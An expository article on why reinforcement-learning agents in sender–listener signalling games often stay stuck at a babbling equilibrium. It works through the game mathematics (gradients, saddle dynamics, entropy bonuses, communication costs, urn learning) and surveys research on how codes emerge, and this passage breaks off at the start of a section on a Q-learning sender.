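# Why agents fail to learn to communicate when listeners ignore messages, and whether rewarding influence helps

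## Two agents learning to use a message channel

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that share a channel but no language begin to pass information through it. In artificial intelligence, the agents are usually neural networks that learn through trial, error and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The symbols they exchange mean nothing at the start and can gain meaning only through training, but often they never do. One agent sends symbols at random, the other ignores them, and the pair does no better than two agents with no channel. This can happen even in a game small enough to solve by hand.

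### A game with two states and two messages

A fair coin puts the world in state 1 or state 2. One agent, the sender, sees the state and sends message X or Y. The other agent, the listener, sees only the message and guesses the state. Both agents get +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, so their interests coincide. Neither message is tied to a state beforehand. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues studied this game with added penalties for sending and listening.

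A policy is an agent's rule giving the probability of each choice in each situation. Here four numbers are enough to write down both policies. The sender sends X with probability $p_1$ in state 1 and $p_2$ in state 2. The listener guesses "state 1" with probability $q_X$ after X and $q_Y$ after Y. The average reward is then

$$(p_1 - p_2)(q_X - q_Y).$$

The listener guesses "state 1" with probability $q_Y + p_1(q_X - q_Y)$ when the state is 1, and with probability $q_Y + p_2(q_X - q_Y)$ when it is 2. With equally likely states and rewards of ±1, the average reward is the first probability minus the second, so the standalone $q_Y$ terms cancel.

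| | Listener: X means 1, Y means 2 | Listener: X means 2, Y means 1 | Listener ignores the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender: X in state 1, Y in state 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sender: Y in state 1, X in state 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sender: same behaviour in both states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two cells with +1 are working codes. Swapping X and Y in both policies turns one code into the other and leaves the reward unchanged, so neither is better. If each agent must pick a rule with no randomness, the sender has four possible rules and so does the listener. Of the sixteen pairs, two earn +1, two earn −1 and twelve earn nothing.

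The bottom-right cell is the babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing alone. Suppose the sender chooses X or Y by coin toss regardless of the state, and the listener chooses its guess by coin toss regardless of the message. If only the sender switches to a perfect code, the average reward is still zero because the guesses do not depend on the message. If only the listener changes, and starts treating X as "state 1", the average reward is also still zero because X carries no information about the state.

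Economists call this kind of channel cheap talk, because its messages are non-binding and affect rewards only through the listener's response. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate it with a job candidate, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who wants to match her to the right job. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and she would get the right job as long as the employer understood the code. But the employer could also ignore whatever she says and always give her the undemanding job, which is its best choice without information, and then it would make no difference what Sally said.

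Farrell and Rabin call that second outcome "absurd" for people who share a language, because such people start from a word's usual meaning and then ask whether to believe the speaker. This is a good reason to set babbling aside when the players are people, but it does not apply to two networks with random initial weights, which have no usual meanings to start from.

### Learning from reward, one agent at a time

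How would two such networks find a code? A common answer is the policy gradient, a learning method that makes choices more probable when higher reward than expected followed them. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ makes choice $a$ in situation $s$, and $J(\theta)$ for its average reward. The rule, in the form that Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use, is

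$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect after making choice $a$ in situation $s$. In words: for each choice, find the change in the parameters that would make it more probable, multiply that change by the reward the choice brings, and average over everything the agent encounters and does. The simplest version, REINFORCE, puts the reward the agent actually got in place of $Q$.

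The formula does not require a model of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from the probability of a whole episode, which is the product of the agent's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient.

Suppose that, in one step of the two-state game, the sender computes $p_1$ by passing one parameter, currently 0, through the logistic function, so that $p_1 = 0.5$. The state is 1, the sender sends X, and the listener guesses right. The derivative of $\log p_1$ is $1 - p_1 = 0.5$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter rises by 0.05 and $p_1$ rises to about 0.512. A wrong guess would have lowered it to about 0.488. Practical versions usually subtract the reward the agent expected from the reward it received, so that only a better-than-expected result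 makes a choice more probable.

With several agents, each one can run this procedure on its own. In the multi-agent formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent differentiates only its own policy, but the reward term depends on all the agents' actions. This is independent training, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The sender treats the listener as the part of the environment that turns messages into rewards of +1 or −1, while the listener treats the message as one more input that may or may not be useful. Neither can access the other's parameters, and each agent's environment changes as the other learns. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) prefer this arrangement in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, partly because people cannot directly adjust each other's brains either.

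### Signalling, listening and bits

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend on what it observes or is about to do, and positive listening means that the listener's behaviour changes with the message it receives. In the two-state game, the first condition is $p_1 \neq p_2$ and the second is $q_X \neq q_Y$. The average reward is the product of one factor for each condition, so neither agent can change it alone while the other's factor is zero. For example, with $p_1 = 0.75$, $p_2 = 0.25$ and $q_X = q_Y = 0.5$, there is some signalling but no listening, and the average reward is $0.5 \times 0 = 0$.

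Measures of signalling and listening use entropy, the unpredictability of a choice, calculated in bits as $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. A sender that uses X and Y equally often has a message entropy of 1 bit, one that sends X nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one that always sends X has 0. Entropy alone cannot distinguish a babbler from a perfect signaller, because both may use X and Y equally often.

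Mutual information can distinguish a code from random messages. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. For messages and states, it equals the entropy of the messages minus their remaining entropy once the state is known. A perfect code scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a speaker that chooses messages by coin toss scores 1 − 1 = 0. The half-formed code with $p_1 = 0.75$ and $p_2 = 0.25$ scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

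On the listener's side, the usual tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $R$: $D(P \,\|\, R) = \sum P \log_2 (P/R)$. It is zero only when the two are equal. For example, a listener might guess "state 1" with probability 0.9 after message X and 0.1 after message Y. If the messages are equally common, its guesses average out at 50–50, and the divergence of its behaviour after X from that average is 0.53 bits. (KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and the divergence of the average from the behaviour after X is 0.74 bits.) Averaging the divergence from the 50–50 average over both messages gives the mutual information between message and guess, which is also 0.53 bits here.

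None of these numbers measures whether the guesses are right. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, distinguishes the information a signal carries about the state from the information it carries about the listener's act, and notes that both can be at their maximum while the listener does the wrong thing every time. A cell with −1 in the table above is such a case, with a full bit of signalling, a full bit of listening, and the worst possible reward. A scheme that rewards agents for bits can therefore reward them even when every guess is wrong.

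### From Lewis's conventions to deep networks

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis introduced sender–receiver games to explain how signals with no built-in meaning could acquire one by convention. He called the working codes signalling systems. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes the general case with N states, N signals and N acts, and a payoff of 1 or 0. There are N factorial working codes, so two states allow two codes and four states allow 24. Lewis asked which outcomes are stable, and Skyrms then asked whether naive learning or evolution would reach them. Economists, following Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, mostly asked how much information survives when sender and listener want different things.

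*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) brought deep reinforcement learning to this problem, comparing two ways of training neural networks to invent a code. In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent learns to estimate the reward that each action and each message will bring, and mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. This is Q-learning, but as with a policy gradient, the agents learn only from reward. One test was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, can leave a light switch on or off for the next visitor, and go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. With three prisoners, RIAL agents found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each had their own network did no better than agents with no channel. RIAL also failed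 to learn a test in which two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to tell the other which it was, one bit at a time.

Foerster and colleagues attribute the difficulty to coordination. A useful message increases reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly, and otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it. Eccles and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem, because a code increases reward only if both agents try matching parts of it at the same time.

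The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), avoids trial and error. During training, the sender's message is a real number that feeds straight into the listener's network, like a connection between two layers. The training program computes the listener's prediction error, works out how a small change in the message would affect it, and passes that derivative back through the channel into the sender's weights. The sender therefore learns which way to adjust its message, whereas in RIAL it gets only a score for the message it sent. Noise on the channel pushes the numbers toward two well-separated values, and after training each number becomes a 0 or 1. DIAL solved the digit task, and the version with one network shared among the agents did best with four prisoners.

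For this shortcut to work, one party must have access to both networks during training, and the messages must be continuous during that time. The sender is also trained on corrections that serve the listener's objective, which is harmless only if the two agents share the same objective. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a continuous channel turns the agents into a single large network. Foerster and colleagues accept the restriction and point out that many real problems fit it, such as a team of robots that learns in a simulator.

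The same trade-off arises with language models. In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe discrete text as an optimisation boundary between agents and let the agents pass internal states instead. With one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 76.7%, compared with 50.0% when the agents exchanged text. But such channels suit compatible models, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) recommends natural language where organisational boundaries or human review matter most.

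Passing gradients does not always work either, even where it is allowed. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) re-tested RIAL and DIAL on simulated robots, using a modern policy gradient algorithm and two bits per message. When a drone had to tell a ground vehicle which of four sectors held the goal, and the message was the only source of that information, RIAL succeeded 99.8% of the time. In a harder task, two arms moved a shared object toward a target that only one of them could see. The success rate was 93.6% with a hand-written sender, 69.1% with RIAL, 56.2% with a channel built on DIAL, and 49.4% with no messages. The difference between the DIAL channel and no messages was not statistically significant. These results come from one family of algorithms and a fixed training budget, so longer training might improve them, but the hand-written sender's success shows that two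 bits were enough for the task.

Agents with different owners, or with interests of their own, usually cannot share gradients and must learn from reward instead. For these agents, the questions that matter are why learning stalls when a working code is available and would benefit both agents, and whether an influence reward can get learning started. An influence reward is given to the sender based on how much its message changed the listener's action probabilities.

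## Why neither agent receives a learning signal

A sender that learns from reward can judge its messages only by what the listener does next. If the listener does the same thing whatever it hears, no message leads to more reward than another. *Learning Translations* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and it follows in a few lines from the policy gradient formula.

### Two gradients that vanish together

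Suppose the listener takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_L(a)$ regardless of the message. In state $s$, a sender that sends message $m$ can expect the reward

$$Q(s,m) = \sum_a \pi_L(a)\, r(s,a) = V(s),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The message does not appear in the sum, so every message has the same value $V(s)$. The sender's gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s P(s)\,V(s) \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid s) = \sum_s P(s)\,V(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid s) = 0.$$

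The middle step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The last step holds because the message probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The sender's gradient is therefore zero whether the listener guesses at random or always makes the same guess, even a good one.

*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) describes the problem for both the sender and the listener. After message $m$, the listener's expected reward from action $a$ is $\sum_s P(s \mid m)\, r(s,a)$. If the messages do not depend on the state, then $P(s \mid m) = P(s)$, and the sum is the same after every message. The listener can still learn which action is best on average, but it cannot learn to respond differently to different messages. Its gradient is therefore zero only in the direction that would make its actions depend on the message, while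 the sender's gradient is zero in every direction. This difference matters when one state is more common than the other.

The policies drift even when the average gradient is zero, because the agents learn from samples. Suppose the sender from the earlier example has a parameter of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the listener guesses by coin toss. Each time state 1 comes up, the sender's parameter moves by about 0.05, up or down depending on which message it sent and whether the guess was right. After 100 such moves, the parameter is typically about 0.5 from its starting value, so $p_1$ is near 0.62 or 0.38, and neither value is better than the other. Longer messages and longer tasks add to the noise. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) attributes the failure of policy gradients in its environment mainly to the randomness of both agents'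 choices early in training, and notes that this randomness affects short guessing games less.

Evolution faces the same problem. Selection can favour one sender over another only if the two earn different rewards, and Cope and McBurney show that all senders earn the same from a random listener's guesses. They also estimate how much harder this makes the search. Let $p$ be the chance that a mutation moves enough probability onto some new action, and let $|A_S|$ and $|A_L|$ be the number of actions open to the sender and the listener. If the listener already responds to each message with a different action, the sender needs one lucky mutation, which has a chance of $p/|A_S|$. If the listener is random, both agents need matching mutations at the same time, and the chance is below $p^2/(|A_S||A_L|)$. With $p = 0.01$ and five actions each, the chances are 1 in 500 and less than 1 in 250,000.

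### A saddle between two codes

Perfect independence is a special case, and two networks with random initial weights will rarely start exactly there. To see what happens nearby, let $x = p_1 - p_2$ be how far the sender separates the two states, and let $y = q_X - q_Y$ be how far the listener separates the two messages. The average reward in the two-state game is then simply

$$R = xy.$$

Lőrincz and colleagues give this expression in their text, but their later formulas have an extra factor of 2. That factor cannot be right, because it would give a perfect code ($x = y = 1$) an average reward of 2 per round, when the maximum in any round is 1. The error probably comes from using the full difference between the reward and the penalty, $1 - (-1) = 2$, as the coefficient instead of half of it. It doubles the apparent value of communication relative to its cost, but does not affect the argument.

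The derivative of $R$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $x$. The size of each agent's gradient is therefore the *other* agent's distance from zero. At $x = y = 0$, the babbling equilibrium, both gradients are zero. If the two agents move together, so that $x = y$, the reward is $x^2$ and rises in both directions, towards one code at $(1, 1)$ and the other at $(-1, -1)$. If they move in opposite directions, so that $x = -y$, the reward is $-x^2$ and falls. The equilibrium is a saddle point because the reward rises along one line through it and falls along another.

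How fast do agents leave it? Suppose that all four probabilities come from logistic functions, as in the earlier example. Near 50–50, a small change in a parameter changes the probability by a quarter as much. That quarter enters once in computing the gradient and once more in turning the parameter's change back into a change in probability. Since $p_1$ rises while $p_2$ falls, the total is doubled:

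$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2 \cdot \frac14 \cdot \frac14 \cdot y = \frac{y}{8}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x}{8}.$$

The sum $x + y$ grows exponentially at a rate of 1/8, and the difference $x - y$ shrinks at the same rate. A pair that starts slightly mismatched, with $x = 0.01$ and $y = -0.006$, still develops a code because the sum is positive. Near the saddle, a pair returns to babbling only if it starts with exactly $x = -y$.

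The growth is slow at first, though. With a learning rate of 0.1, and following the average gradient without any sampling noise, a pair that starts at $x = y = 0.01$ progresses like this:

| Rounds | $x$ and $y$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| about 185 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| about 340 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| about 600 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Someone watching only the reward would see almost nothing for the first 185 rounds. Starting ten times closer to zero adds roughly another 185.

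Sampling noise hides even this growth. When $y = 0.01$, the sender's update after a visit to state 1 averages 0.0005 in the useful direction, but each single update is about 0.05 in size. The useful part would take roughly 10,000 visits to stand out from the noise. But the noise also moves $x$ and $y$ away from zero, and once they are far enough away, the gradients dominate. Babbling is unstable in this bare game, and Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, proved that almost all starting points lead to a code under a standard model of evolution. The saddle can explain a slow start, but agents will stay there only if something pushes them back.

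### Bonuses for randomness

One candidate is a standard part of the training recipe. Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for randomness in a policy, to stop an agent from settling too early on one choice. Suppose that each agent gets a bonus of $k$ times the average entropy of its own choices, measured with natural logarithms. Near 50–50, the derivative of the entropy with respect to a logistic parameter $\theta$ is about $-\theta/4$, and each state comes up half the time, so the bonus adds a pull of $-k\theta/8$ towards zero. The same applies to the listener and its two messages. In terms of $x$ and $y$,

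$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{y - kx}{8}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x - ky}{8}.$$

Along the line $x = y$ the growth rate is now $(1-k)/8$. A weight of $k = 0.5$ halves the speed at which a code develops. With a weight above 1 the rate is negative, so any weak code shrinks back to nothing and the saddle becomes a stable resting point.

Below the threshold, the bonus also limits how good the code can get. The agents converge to a point where $x = \tanh(y/k)$ and $y = \tanh(x/k)$. At $k = 0.5$ this gives $x = y \approx 0.96$, a nearly perfect code. At $k = 0.9$ it gives about 0.52, for an average reward of only 0.28, and at $k = 1$ both codes reduce to babbling.

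Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found the same kind of threshold in a related setting. Their agents each choose between two actions, and an exploration rate sets how randomly they choose. In coordination games, where the agents do best by matching, learning can have three resting points when exploration is low. Above a critical rate, only one remains, and learning reaches it from every starting point. For a game that pays +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, their formula gives a critical rate of exactly 1, which agrees with the calculation above.

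The threshold for the bonus weight is proportional to the value of communicating, so it can be much lower than 1. If a perfect code adds $V$ to the average reward, so that $R = Vxy$, the threshold is $k = V$. In a task where the code is worth 0.04, a bonus weight of 0.05 is therefore enough to make babbling stable. Tasks in which agents earn most of their reward without messages are vulnerable to this problem.

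Babbling in the original game is stable only when $k_S k_L > 1$, where $k_S$ and $k_L$ are the sender's and listener's bonus weights. If the two states are equally common, a bonus for only one agent slows the growth of a code but cannot stop it.

### Costs that arrive before the benefits

Lőrincz and colleagues studied a different push towards silence. In their version of the game, the sender speaks with probability $\alpha$ and pays $c_A$ each time, while the listener listens with probability $\beta$ and pays $c_B$. If either agent opts out, the listener guesses by coin toss. With the factor of 2 corrected, the average rewards are

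$$R_A = \alpha\beta xy - \alpha c_A, \qquad R_B = \alpha\beta xy - \beta c_B.$$

The sender gains from speaking more often only if $\beta xy > c_A$. In the simulations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ started at 0.75, and the other four probabilities started at random between 0.4 and 0.6. So $x$ and $y$ were at most 0.2 in size, and $\beta xy$ was at most 0.03. Any cost above 0.03 gave the sender a reason to speak less from the first update, even though a perfect code would make speaking worthwhile at a cost of almost 1.

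Speaking less also slows the separation that would make speaking worthwhile, because the gradient for $x$ is now $\alpha\beta y$, which shrinks whenever $\alpha$ or $\beta$ drops. Communication therefore develops only if $x$ and $y$ grow large enough before $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fall too far. Suppose both agents start at $x = y = 0.05$, with a learning rate of 0.05 applied directly to the probabilities and no sampling noise. If speaking and listening each reduce reward by 0.2, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fall by about 0.01 per round and reach zero after about 75 rounds. By then $x$ and $y$ have grown only to about 0.2, and a code of that strength adds 0.04 to reward, a fifth of what speaking or listening subtracts. If each reduces reward by 0.05 instead, $x$ and $y$ reach 0.27 after about 33 rounds, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still near 0.69. From then on, communicating adds more reward than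 it subtracts, so the agents learn the code.

Costs also make silence a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that changes its behavior alone does worse. In the free game, an agent that deviates from babbling on its own loses nothing. With costs, a sender that speaks to a listener that ignores it loses $c_A$, and a listener that attends to a silent sender loses $c_B$. Learners tend to stay at strict equilibria. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, proved a local version of this for equilibria that use every signal. In their experiments, learners also settled reliably on a strict equilibrium where the sender sends the same signal in every state, provided it was the game's only pure equilibrium. Convergence was less reliable in games with several equilibria of that kind.

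The simulations of Lőrincz and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They averaged 1,000 runs per setting, each with up to 1,000 rounds, and counted a run as a success if the pair then guessed right 100 times in a row. For agents using policy gradients, success became rarer as the cost rose, and at high cost the pairs did not learn to communicate. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) reports that its agents learned to communicate only if signalling and responding each brought a net gain. Such a gain is not sufficient, because pairs in the 2006 simulations failed at high cost even though a working code was always worth more than its cost.

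Pairs did much better when the agents modelled each other. An agent with a "1-step" model estimates its partner's policy by counting the partner's past choices, then switches to the best response. If the listener is even slightly more likely to guess "state 1" after X than after Y, the sender immediately starts sending X every time in state 1. A gradient learner would take a step proportional to $y$, but this agent uses only the sign of $y$, so a tiny difference is enough. Pairs that included such an agent learned to communicate even at high cost. When one agent also predicted its partner's best response, the pair agreed in a single step after about ten rounds of estimation.

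But when *both* agents looked two steps ahead, only about half the runs succeeded. Each agent kept to its own initial tendency and expected the other to adapt. This works if the two random tendencies match, which they do half the time.

The results do not quite support the paper's argument that agents must have access to each other's rewards, or the suggestion in its title that a "mind model" is necessary for communication to emerge. One of the gradient methods estimated the partner's policy from the same counts and still failed at high cost, so the information alone was not enough. The paper describes the 1-step agent as sensing its partner's rewards, but the rule in the appendix uses only the agent's own cost and its counts. The jump to a best response seems to have made the difference. The paper also points out that an agent with a fixed policy can act as a teacher for the other, without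 any modelling.

Communicating can reduce the sender's reward even when there is no explicit penalty for sending a message. In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the sender's ordinary actions double as its messages. The sender learns which of two equally likely items it should convey, and picks an action worth 4, 3 or 0. The receiver then guesses the item, and a right guess is worth $\zeta$. A sender that first learns to maximise its immediate reward picks the action worth 4 for both items, so the receiver learns nothing from watching it and the pair earns $4 + \zeta/2$ on average. If the sender instead used the action worth 4 for one item and the action worth 3 for the other, and the receiver understood this code, they would average $3.5 + \zeta$, which is better whenever $\zeta$ is above 1. But if the sender adopts the code while the receiver still ignores its actions,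 the sender gives up 0.5 on average and the receiver's guesses don't improve.

Cope and McBurney calculated how accurate a code must be to replace silence when the sender can either signal or take a separate action that earns the team $u$. A right guess by the listener earns 1, and there are $|Z|$ equally likely states, so the best silent strategy earns $u + 1/|Z|$ on average. If the agents have already found that strategy, a greedy optimiser will switch to a communicating one only if the listener's accuracy after a signal exceeds this value. With four states and $u = 0.5$, accuracy must exceed 75%. The optimiser would reject a code that had improved from 25% to 70% accuracy, even though a perfect code would earn 0.25 more than silence.

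The order of learning therefore matters. The same analysis shows that any improvement in accuracy is enough if the sender is still signalling all the time to a listener that guesses at random, because that pair has already given up $u$. Agents that have learned to do well without messages need a large improvement.

### When ignoring a weak code is correct

Even free messages can fail to start a code if one state is more common than the other. Let state 1 have a probability of 0.9, and keep the rewards at +1 and −1. A listener that always guesses "state 1" is right 90% of the time and earns 0.8 on average, so a perfect code can add at most 0.2. After hearing message $m$, the listener should switch to "state 2" only if $0.1\,P(m \mid 2) > 0.9\,P(m \mid 1)$, or

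$$\frac{P(m \mid 2)}{P(m \mid 1)} > 9.$$

Suppose the sender uses X in state 1 and Y in state 2, and follows this code 80% of the time. That gives $x = 0.6$, which would be valuable if the states were equally common. But Y is only four times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, and after Y is sent the chance of state 2 is still just 31%. A listener that followed the code would be right 80% of the time and earn 0.6, which is less than it earns by ignoring the sender, so it ignores the sender. The code is worth following only if it is more than 90% accurate.

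This changes what the agents learn first. With equally common states, the listener's only learning signal near babbling is proportional to $x$, so it is weak. Here the listener also has a signal to guess "state 1" whatever the message, and it learns to do so quickly because the strength of that signal does not depend on $x$. Once it guesses "state 1" with a probability of 0.99, a small change in one of its logistic parameters shifts that probability about 25 times less than it would at 50–50. The listener then responds almost identically to X and Y, so $y$ is close to zero, which makes the sender's gradient close to zero too.

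Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) analysed this case in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* using replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. If the common state has probability $p$, the model has a line of resting points where listeners always guess that state and the senders' code can have any accuracy between $1 - p$ and $p$. At $p = 0.9$ the range is 0.1 to 0.9, which matches the nine-times rule. A whole region of starting points leads to this line. In simulations Huttegger reports, that region is nearly as large as the one leading to working codes when $p$ is very close to 1.

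They then added a small, constant rate of experimentation, and found that the outcome depends on the *ratio* between the listeners' rate and the senders'. A stable point without communication exists if this ratio is below

$$\frac{2(2p-1)^2}{1 - 2p + 2p^2}.$$

The threshold is about 0.15 at $p = 0.6$. At $p = 0.9$ it is about 1.56, which means listeners would have to experiment over one and a half times as much as senders. A listener that occasionally tries responding to messages gives the sender something to learn from, whereas random messages from the sender weaken any code that has begun to form. Simulations suggested that above the threshold, almost every starting point leads to a code.

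Eccles and colleagues argue more generally that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. Babbling can therefore persist, even though they note that one agent's slight use of the channel would seem to give the other something to learn. Entropy bonuses make this worse by pushing the sender's messages towards randomness. The two-state game shows why these bonuses are so harmful when the listener ignores messages. When the states are equally common, a bonus for the sender alone cannot stabilise babbling. But when one state dominates and the listener has stopped responding, only the bonus still affects what the sender learns, so any positive weight on it will erode even a code that was 80% accurate.

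They also measured the missing learning signals during training. In their test, the sender and listener each see one handwritten digit, and the listener must name the sum. At regular intervals, they calculated how much reward the listener could gain by using the current messages as well as possible, and how much the sender could gain by choosing the best messages for the current listener. In the two-state game, these quantities are the sizes of $x$ and $y$. With ordinary training, both stayed low throughout, and none of 50 runs ended with an average reward above 0.2. The final reward was 0.1, which a listener can get without messages.

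This is good evidence that neither agent had much to learn from the other, but it does not confirm the explanation that there is a single best silent policy. The ten digits are about equally common, so a listener that knows only its own digit faces ten nearly equally likely sums. The digit task therefore resembles the game with equally common states, where babbling is a saddle point and not a trap. With 20 possible messages and 19 possible answers, a slow start from very weak separation may be enough to explain why those runs never learned to communicate.

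## When learners escape without help

The 50 failed runs on the digit task contrast with a theorem about much simpler learners, which do little more than count past successes. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that two such agents can start from babbling and reach a perfect code without help in the game with two equally likely states.

### Two agents with urns

The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked X and one marked Y. The listener has one urn for each message, and each starts with one ball for each possible guess. To choose, an agent draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or message it sees, then puts it back. If the guess is right, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, and if it is wrong, the urns stay the same.

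Suppose the first success comes in state 1 with message X. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two X balls and one Y ball, so $p_1$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while $p_2$ stays at 1/2. The listener's urn for X holds two "state 1" balls and one "state 2" ball, so $q_X$ also rises to 2/3. The sender's separation $x$ and the listener's separation $y$ are now both 1/6, and the chance of a right guess rises from 50% to 51.4%.

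Every success adds a matching pair of balls in this way, so the number of X balls in the sender's urn for state 1 always equals the number of "state 1" balls in the listener's urn for X. The same holds for the other three pairs, so $x$ and $y$ always have the same sign. At the saddle, reward falls if the sender leans towards one code and the listener towards the other, but these agents can never move in that direction.

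Argiento and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the share of right guesses approaches 100% and each of the two codes emerges half the time. On average, the contents of the urns follow a differential equation. Its resting points are the two codes and a surface of babbling points, where the sender mixes X and Y in the same proportions in both states. Any departure from that surface tends to grow, and the random draws keep causing departures. The result also holds for any other positive numbers of starting balls, although one code may then be more likely than the other.

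The theorem sets no time limit, however. Each new ball changes the probabilities less as the urns fill up, and calculating the average change near babbling shows that $x$ doubles only when the number of balls doubles. If the sender's urns hold 1,000 balls and $x$ is 0.01, they must hold about 10,000 before $x$ reaches 0.1. About half the guesses succeed at that stage, so adding those 9,000 balls takes about 18,000 rounds. Pairs that start with nearly empty urns should usually avoid the delay, because their first few successes change the probabilities a lot.

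### Codes that merge some meanings

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the analysis to any number of states and messages. They proved that the expected reward rises on average and settles at a value that can be below the maximum. The final codes can be drawn as a diagram, with a line between a state and a message whenever the sender keeps using that message in that state. The diagram splits into separate groups, each with only one state or only one message. A state with several messages has synonyms, while a message that covers several states is a bottleneck, because the listener cannot tell which state it stands for. Learning reaches every arrangement of this kind with positive probability.

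For example, suppose there are three states and three messages, X, Y and Z. The sender uses X or Y in state 1, and Z in states 2 and 3. The listener guesses "state 1" after X or Y, and guesses at random between states 2 and 3 after Z. The pair is right two-thirds of the time. It could be right every time if Y stood for state 3, but even though the code already partly works, the agents face the joint exploration problem again, because neither can make that change alone. If the sender tries Y in state 3, the listener guesses "state 1" and is always wrong, whereas Z would have worked half the time. If the listener starts guessing "state 3" after Y, it is also always wrong, because the sender uses Y only in state 1.

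When all states are equally likely, the success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. Hu and colleagues give an example that reaches 80% of the maximum, as would five states in four groups. The worst arrangement of $n$ states and $n$ messages has only two groups, so its success rate is $2/n$, compared with $1/n$ for babbling. With 20 states, a pair of agents in this arrangement would be right 10% of the time.

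Large populations can get stuck at the same codes. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that, with three or more states, the replicator dynamics always lead from a whole region of starting points to partly merged codes. Christina Pawlowitsch showed that these codes are neutrally stable, which means that a small group with a different strategy cannot do better than everyone else but may do equally well. Perfect codes are evolutionarily stable, so any small group that departs from one does worse.

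In the three-state example, a sender that always uses X in state 1 earns as much as one that alternates between X and Y. If every sender stopped using Y, listeners would lose nothing by treating Y as "state 3", and senders could then benefit from using it that way. But while some senders still use Y in state 1, a listener that reinterprets it does worse. The replicator dynamics have no random drift that could move the population to a point where no sender uses Y.

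Random variation can get a population past this obstacle. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) analyses a model in which a finite number of agents usually copy the most successful agent's language and occasionally mutate. As mutations become rarer, the population spends almost all its time using maximally efficient languages, whatever languages it started with. Ties are decided at random, so an equally good variant can still spread by chance. This result describes the very long run, though, and rarer mutations also mean longer waits. The model also relies on agents copying successful rivals, and two networks in training have no such population to copy from.

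When some states are more common than others, the outcome depends on how much listeners experiment relative to senders. In the full two-state game, equal rates leave a stable outcome without communication once the common state's probability, $p$, is above about 0.79, because the threshold for the ratio of the two rates then exceeds 1. Huttegger and colleagues write that equal rates are enough for almost every starting point to lead to a code. This holds for every $p$ in a simplified version of the game that Hofbauer and Huttegger solve first, where the threshold is $(2p-1)^2$ and never exceeds 1.

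### A Q-learning sender that starts at babbling

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) prove a stronger guarantee for the version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which both agents want the same outcome. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener answers with a number. Both agents lose the square of the difference between the state and the answer, so a small error reduces their payoffs less than a large one. The main simulations use 21 equally likely states, spaced 0.05 apart, and 21 messages.

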